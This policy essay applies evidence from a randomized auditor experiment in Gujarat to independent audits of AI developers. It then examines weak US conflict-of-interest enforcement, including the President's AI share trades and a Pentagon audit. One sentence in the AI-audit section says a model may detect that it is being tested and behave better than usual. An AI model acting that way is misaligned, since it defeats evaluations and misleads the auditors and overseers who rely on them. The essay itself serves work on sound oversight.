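The best evidence on auditors whom companies choose and pay comes from Gujarat, India, where plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

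They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives in four ways:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed fee that covered the cost of taking proper measurements.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings, usually within a few weeks. These were the back-checks.
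- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings had matched the back-checks closely.

The researchers also had engineers check readings at control plants, which were still under the existing system. Auditors reported that only 7% of these plants broke the limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually did. Many of their readings fell just below the limit, as if they had chosen numbers that would let the plant pass. Some auditors had probably not taken the measurements at all.

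Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups during the same period, and they reported more honestly where the new rules applied. This is strong evidence that the incentives, rather than differences between auditors, caused the improvement.

Pollution also fell at the treatment plants, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group. Most of this modest average drop came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator tended to reserve its heaviest penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme cases.

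Because the treatment plants got all the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little without back-checks, since an auditor who has no reason to please the plant may still want to save the cost of a visit. A government that adopted only the cheapest change might therefore get weaker results.

### What would carry over to AI audits

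The incentive problem is nearly the same for AI. A developer that picks its auditor can look for a lenient one and drop one who finds too many problems. Amodei and Altman have promoted outside evaluators, but developers can limit the evaluators' access and stop using them, as the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* notes.

The six companies could instead pay into a common pool, which would have $60 million a year if each paid $10 million. An independent body would draw an auditor for each company from a list of qualified firms, leaving out any firm that had helped to build that company's controls. It would also have to stop auditors from selling other services to the companies, or the auditors could still hope to be rewarded with that work.

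Back-checks might work better for AI than for chimneys. Smoke varies from day to day, but a developer can save an exact copy of a model and let a second team repeat the same tests on it. If an auditor has falsified five results and the second team repeats one test in five, chosen at random, the team has a 67% chance of repeating at least one of the falsified tests (1 − 0.8⁵).

Repeating a test catches a false report, but it doesn't reveal whether the test was badly chosen. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and a standard way to measure it, whereas nobody has agreed what result would show that an AI agent is safe to release. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that a test may show only that an agent booked the right flight and miss a huge mistake it made along the way. Two honest teams could repeat such a test, get the same answer and both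 be wrong. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual, as a factory might run more cleanly on the day of a visit.

Random assignment would be harder too. If only four firms can test a frontier model, each developer will keep getting the same auditors. Developers could also reasonably object to showing their most valuable secrets to a firm they didn't choose, which might audit a competitor next year. Letting each developer reject one firm from the list, without giving a reason, might be a fair compromise.

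The largest difference is enforcement. Gujarat's plants cut their pollution because a regulator that could close them read the audit reports. Under the accord, an AI auditor reports to the company's own board, and the company faces no penalty for ignoring the findings. Without a penalty, better incentives for auditors would probably improve the reports more than the companies' behaviour. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the president's AI task force, has suggested a middle course in which auditors report to boards while the government checks compliance and can enforce it, according to MeriTalk.

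### Independence from the government

A public body could run the pool or test the models itself. Its staff would have no contract to lose, and conflict-of-interest rules could keep them from owning AI shares, but they would still answer to superiors.

The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Two former government officials described the arrangement anonymously. Critics feared that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the industry.

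The centre was already in a weak position. In April the White House asked its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign a few days into the job. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In June officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart.

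None of these pressures required anyone at the centre to own shares. A tester who has sold all her AI holdings can still lose her job for an unwelcome finding, and a full disclosure of her finances would not reveal that pressure.

The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. A spokeswoman had said in June that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that the administration was working closely together. Some people think a link to the White House could bring the centre more attention and money. That is plausible, and the centre's tests are not much use if nobody listens to it. Security officials may have good reasons to keep some results secret, such as the details of how a model breaks into computer systems. But secrecy makes it much harder for outsiders to tell whether someone has changed a finding for political reasons.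 The centre could publish a summary of each assessment and withhold only the dangerous details.

The EU's AI Act addresses both kinds of pressure in its rules for a scientific panel of outside experts. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. Under Article 68, panel members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not seek or take instructions from anyone, including the Commission, and they must publish a declaration of their interests. The AI Office must manage any conflicts of interest. Panel members can formally alert the office if they suspect that a model poses a serious risk across the EU.

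These rules are broader than any in the White House accord, but the Act leaves some details open. It sets no limit on shareholdings, so someone has to decide whether an expert with $5,000 of Microsoft shares is independent of Microsoft. A strict standard of independence would rule out many of the people who know most about frontier models, since universities and AI companies often share staff and research money. The Commission also selects the panel, so an expert who wants another term has some reason to avoid annoying it.

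## Enforcement and the people outside the rules

An auditor who finds a conflict of interest needs someone with the power to act on it. In the US executive branch, agency ethics officers, inspectors general, the Office of Government Ethics and the Justice Department share that power. The President can dismiss the heads of most of these bodies, and the main criminal conflict-of-interest statute doesn't apply to the President.

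### From a suspicion to a charge

Suppose a Pentagon official owns $200,000 of shares in an AI supplier, and a colleague suspects she recommended its software. The colleague can report this to the agency's ethics officer or inspector general.

| Body | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Agency ethics officer | Compare her disclosure form with her duties; advise her to step aside or sell; refer the case | Compel evidence or punish her |
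| Inspector general | Demand agency records, interview staff, subpoena the supplier's documents and report the findings | Discipline her or bring charges |
| Office of Government Ethics | Write the civil rules, review agencies' ethics programmes and order corrective action | Rule that she committed a crime |
| Justice Department | Prosecute her, sue for a civil penalty or drop the case | Discipline her, which is up to her agency |

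The ethics officer has the best chance of preventing a breach, but mainly sees what officials choose to report. If an official describes her situation fully and follows the officer's advice in good faith, her agency generally can't discipline her under the civil rules, and prosecutors will take the advice into account. Advice that is too lenient can therefore prevent a case from being brought.

An inspector general who has reasonable grounds to suspect a federal crime must tell the attorney general. Only the Justice Department can enforce section 208, the statute on financial conflicts. If the department declines, the agency can still dismiss the official for breaking the civil rules.

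The Office of Government Ethics does less policing than its name suggests. If an agency ignores its orders, the office can notify the President and Congress, according to *Letter from Sen. Schiff and Colleagues to WH on OGE Director Vacancy* (Schiff, 2026). Its officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that they oversee ethics programmes and don't monitor individual employees.

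The GAO tried to find out whether staff of DOGE, the cost-cutting effort led by Elon Musk, had filed financial disclosures. MeriTalk's *GAO Says Missing Records Obscure DOGE Ethics, Disclosure Compliance* reports that the GAO identified 206 people who had held DOGE posts in the Executive Office of the President, but the Executive Office did not respond to requests for their records. Ten of the 25 other agencies the GAO asked also failed to supply records in time. The Office of Government Ethics had not reviewed an ethics programme in the Executive Office since 2023. Neither the GAO nor the ethics office could confirm whether all the staff had filed the right forms.

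### How often prosecutors bring cases

Prosecutions are rare, considering that the executive branch has more than two million employees. The *2001 Conflict of Interest Prosecution Survey* (Comstock, 2002) counted five new ones in 2001 under five conflict-of-interest statutes combined. TRAC, a research organisation that collects federal court and prosecution data, counted two under section 208 in fiscal 2026, though that count may not cover the whole year.

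These figures could mean that most officials obey the law, because they can sell the conflicting asset, step aside or get a waiver. Prosecutors may also prefer to charge bribery or false statements instead when they have the evidence. But if even 200 officials a year broke section 208, two prosecutions a year would give each a 1% chance of being charged, well below the 5% chance of detection in the earlier model of temptation.

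TRAC's *Official Corruption Prosecutions for October 2025* reports that prosecutions for official corruption of all kinds were down 25.9% from a year earlier but up 16.4% from 2020. That category is much wider than conflicts of interest, so we can't tell whether enforcement of section 208 has changed.

There is better evidence that inspectors general are doing less. President Trump fired at least 17 within a month of returning to office. A federal judge later found that eight of the firings broke a law requiring notice to Congress, but did not reinstate those eight. In the first half of fiscal 2026, inspectors general in cabinet departments issued 25% fewer investigative reports and 15% fewer audit reports than their 2020–2024 average, according to *Trump's gutting of oversight bodies makes Congress's role more critical*, by the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington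 (CREW). CREW is a critic of the administration, but it took these figures from the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the civil service.

An office that issues fewer reports might not detect proportionally less, since it could drop its least useful work. If detection did fall by a quarter, the chance of detection in the model would drop from 5% to 3.75%, and the expected cost of a biased decision from $10,000 to $8,750. The change is modest for one official, but it applies to everyone the inspectors watch.

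### An ethics office without a director

David Huitema became director of the Office of Government Ethics in late 2024, after the Senate confirmed him for a five-year term with no Republican votes (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Fires Top Ethics Official Overseeing Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). Trump removed him on 10 February 2025.

The office's chief of staff, Shelley Finlayson, briefly took over. Trump then named Doug Collins, the veterans secretary, as acting head. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, followed in April. In August Trump appointed Eric Ueland, a senior official at the White House budget office. CREW's *Trump’s unprecedented meddling has turned OGE into a revolving door* (2025) counted Ueland as the fourth person to lead the office that year.

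Collins and Greer ran an office that helps police cabinet members, including themselves. They could have left decisions about their own finances to career staff, but those staff would have been reviewing their boss.

Ueland left in early December 2025, as the 300-day legal limit on acting directors was about to expire. Senator Adam Schiff and six other Democrats complained in May 2026 that the office still had no leader and could not function as Congress intended. It did keep up some routine work, such as issuing the certificate of divestiture for Emil Michael's xAI shares on 18 December and later publishing the President's disclosures. Career staff can process forms without a director, but they would find it much harder to order a cabinet secretary or the White House to correct a breach.

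In June 2026 Trump nominated Michael Chamberlain, founder of the conservative-leaning watchdog Protect the Public's Trust, to head the ethics office. *Trump picks conservative watchdog to head ethics office* (Bogardus, 2026) reports that Chamberlain had often filed ethics complaints against President Biden's appointees. Public Domain's *This Dark Money Political Operative Could Soon Become Trump’s Ethics Chief*, a critical account, reports that in October 2025 Chamberlain urged the Interior Department's inspector general not to investigate a Trump appointee who had been an oil lobbyist. Chamberlain did not respond to the outlet. Richard Painter, the former Bush ethics lawyer, said there was "some truth" in Chamberlain's complaints about the Biden administration but called him "highly partisan".

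The Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs scheduled Chamberlain's hearing for 19 November (*Nominations*, 2026). The same hearing covered Ueland's nomination to lead the GAO, which had failed to get the DOGE records.

### Why the President is exempt

Congress excluded the President and Vice President from section 208 in 1989. The Justice Department had already argued that the statute didn't apply to them in 1974, when Congress was considering Nelson Rockefeller, an extremely rich man, for Vice President.

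The constitutional argument for exempting the President is that some powers belong to the President alone. A cabinet secretary with a conflict can leave a decision to someone else, but nobody else can veto a bill or command the armed forces. A law that made it a crime to use those powers while owning certain shares could stop the President from doing the job. It could also, in effect, add a qualification for office to those set by the Constitution.

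This is a good argument against compulsory recusal but a weaker one against a duty to sell or a ban on trading, because a President who sold every AI share on the first day would keep every power of the office. Opponents can still argue that a duty to sell adds a qualification for office, though Presidents already have to file financial disclosures as a condition of the job.

The argument is also weaker for the Vice President, whose main constitutional tasks are to preside over the Senate and break its tied votes. Much of the President's power over AI, including export controls, comes from ordinary laws. Congress could give those decisions to an official who must obey section 208, although the President could often still pressure or dismiss that official.

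Several other rules still bind a President:

- **The STOCK Act** requires reports of share trades and confirms that the President owes a duty of trust under insider-trading law.
- **Bribery law** applies in principle. But the Justice Department's policy is not to prosecute a sitting President, and in 2024 the Supreme Court gave former Presidents broad immunity for official acts.
- **The Constitution's emoluments clauses** forbid certain payments from foreign states without Congress's consent, and payments from the US government or the states beyond the President's salary.
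- **Congress** can investigate a President, and can remove one by impeachment and conviction.

The clause on foreign payments could matter for AI. *White House faces questions over UAE royal's investment* (Bruggeman and Brennan, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that a firm linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a member of Abu Dhabi's royal family, agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The sale took place four days before the 2025 inauguration, and as much as $187 million may have gone to the family up front. Months later, the administration agreed to supply the United Arab Emirates with advanced AI chips.

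A spokesman for World Liberty said that Trump was not involved in the sale and that any link to the chip decision was "100% false". The White House counsel, David Warrington, said the President "has no involvement in business deals that would implicate his constitutional responsibilities". The order of events doesn't prove a link, and Trump may have favoured the chip sales anyway. It is also unsettled whether buying part of a President's company counts as a forbidden payment, because lawsuits over Trump's first-term businesses ended without a Supreme Court ruling on what the emoluments clauses mean.

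### President Trump's AI shares

Besides the January purchases of Nvidia and AMD shares, Senator Warren's office and Roytburg (2026), in *How Trump’s ‘unusual’ brokerage account traded around his own market-moving decisions*, point to these AI-related trades in Trump's disclosure for the first three months of 2026:

| Trade in 2026 | Nearby event |
|---|---|
| 21 January: bought tens of thousands of dollars of Microsoft | The next day, the Pentagon announced a $170 million Air Force cloud contract for Microsoft |
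| 10 February: bought at least $1 million of Nvidia | The same day, the Vice President announced approval to sell 41,000 more Nvidia chips for a project in Armenia |
| 10 February: sold $5 million to $25 million each of Microsoft, Amazon and Meta | Shortly before, news leaked of a plan to spare Microsoft, Amazon and Google from chip tariffs |
| 10 February: bought $1 million to $5 million of Dell | On 8 May, Trump told a White House audience to "go out and buy a Dell" |
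| March: bought up to $545,000 of Palantir | On 10 April, Trump praised Palantir online and gave its stock-market ticker |

Some of these trades do not look like attempts to profit from secret plans. The account sold Microsoft and Amazon shares just as a policy that would help those companies was emerging. It had also sold up to $5.3 million of Palantir shares in February, so Trump may have owned less of the company when he praised it than he had in January. On 23 March, the account bought energy shares as Trump's announcement of talks with Iran pushed oil prices down by nearly 11% that day. Someone trading on advance knowledge of the announcement would have sold energy shares beforehand.

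Trump signed the report on 8 May. He had to disclose the Nvidia purchase of 10 February by 27 March, so he was six weeks late, and he was 11 weeks late in disclosing the purchases of 6 January. According to NOTUS's *What Donald Trump Knows About His Stock Investments* (2026), the filings indicate that he paid a $200 fine. The trades were together worth at least $220 million, so the fine was less than a millionth of their value.

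Outsiders waited even longer to learn about Trump's share trades in 2025. His earlier reports had shown mostly bond trades for that year, but his annual report, published on 30 June 2026, listed thousands of share trades. So anyone who wanted to check for purchases of AI shares around the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 seems to have had to wait almost a year.

The President's representatives have described the account in different ways. The Trump Organization, his family business, said outside financial institutions had sole authority over trades and used automated systems. Davis Ingle, a White House spokesman, said the assets were "in a trust managed by his children" and that there were "no conflicts of interest". Trump's son Eric called it a blind trust invested in "broad market indexes".

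Parts of this are compatible with each other. The children could run a trust that hires outside managers, and those managers could copy an index by buying shares in hundreds of companies separately, which would produce thousands of trades. But copying an index wouldn't easily explain why the account put at least $1 million into Kura Sushi USA, a small restaurant chain. And the trust can't be blind in the usual sense, because Trump signed a list of what it had bought.

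Independent managers would make it much less likely that Trump used secret information to choose trades, but they wouldn't stop him from making decisions that favour shares he knows he owns. Painter said of the Iran war that Trump's lack of control over the accounts was "beside the point" because he controlled the decision to fight.

A President who knows he owns Nvidia shares and decides who may buy its chips has a conflict of interest under the definition used here. The White House's denial is easier to defend if it means Trump has broken no conflict-of-interest law, because the main one exempts the President.

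### The Pentagon's audit of technology awards

On 20 November 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general announced an audit of how officials award contracts, loans, grants and investments to defence technology companies. Auditors will check whether the process followed the law, particularly in its "controls for preventing improper influence and safeguarding nonpublic information", according to a memo quoted in RedState's *The Pentagon Has Flunked Nine Straight Audits* (2026). They will prioritise large awards in AI, drones, rocketry and rare earth minerals.

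The audit covers purchases by the Army, Navy, Air Force and Space Force, according to LB.ua's *Генеральний інспектор Пентагону проведе масштабний аудит оборонних контрактів* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. It also covers the Office of Strategic Capital and the Economic Defense Unit, two Pentagon offices that finance companies or try to speed up weapons production.

Four Democratic lawmakers had asked for a review in August. The Washington Post had identified 15 companies that were backed by investment firms linked to Donald Trump Jr. and Eric Trump and had received at least $3.2 billion in federal contracts, loans and investments. Those companies could receive another $3.1 billion through contract options, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Audit Targets 'Improper Influence' Risks*. One of the companies is Anduril, which makes AI-enabled weapons.

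Radar Online's *Eric and Donald Trump Jr.'s $3.2Billion Pentagon Business Ties Spark Watchdog Audit* (2026) points out that the audit covers the industry broadly and does not single out the Trump family's businesses. The audit has not established any wrongdoing. The brothers' spokesperson called the allegations "a deliberate distortion of the facts", and a spokesman for Trump Jr. said he plays no part in his firms' dealings with federal agencies. The Pentagon said political connections play no role in its funding decisions.

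Section 208 would not cover these investments even if it applied to the President, because it doesn't count the interests of adult children. The audit could still reveal whether anyone in government intervened for a company or gave investors advance notice of an award. Auditors will have more difficulty detecting an official who favoured a company to please the President without being asked, because that official's paperwork might be perfect. They could look for a pattern of such favouritism by comparing the companies' success rate with that of similar applicants without ties to the family.

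The inspector general acknowledged that a lack of resources had limited the audit's scope. Congress may go further, since Democrats take control of both chambers in January and have promised to investigate Pentagon contracts.

### Evidence from random audits

Experiments and lotteries elsewhere suggest that independent audits can reduce corruption. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), by Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, compares municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. This comparison was possible because the lottery drew some municipalities more than once.

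Corruption was 8% lower in municipalities with a previous audit. An audit also raised the chance of later legal action by 20%. Avis, Ferraz and Finan estimate that most of the reduction came from a greater fear of prosecution and other penalties besides losing an election. The 8% may understate the programme's effect, because the lottery could also have deterred mayors whose municipalities had not yet been audited.

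Benjamin Olken found a similar benefit in an experiment with more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, published in 2007. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% cut missing spending by eight percentage points. Missing spending was the gap between what a village claimed to have spent and what engineers estimated the road should have cost.

These results may not carry over to a national leader. A Brazilian mayor can't dismiss the federal auditors or choose the federal prosecutors, whereas a US President can remove inspectors general and the attorney general. Fear of legal penalties, which seems to explain most of the effect in Brazil, is also much weaker for a President, whom section 208 exempts and the Justice Department won't prosecute in office. The harm is harder to measure, too. An engineer can estimate what a road should have cost, but there is no similar test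 for whether a President loosened chip export controls for a good reason.

Random audits would work better for lower-ranking officials. Each year, inspectors general could draw a random sample of AI contracts and export licences and compare the responsible officials' holdings with their decisions. The Pentagon's audit gives priority to large awards, which makes sense when auditors are scarce, but officials who handle small awards have little reason to fear an audit. Adding a few small awards at random would give all of them some chance of being audited. The auditors would also need a reliable way to get the records, which the GAO lacked when the Executive Office ignored its requests.
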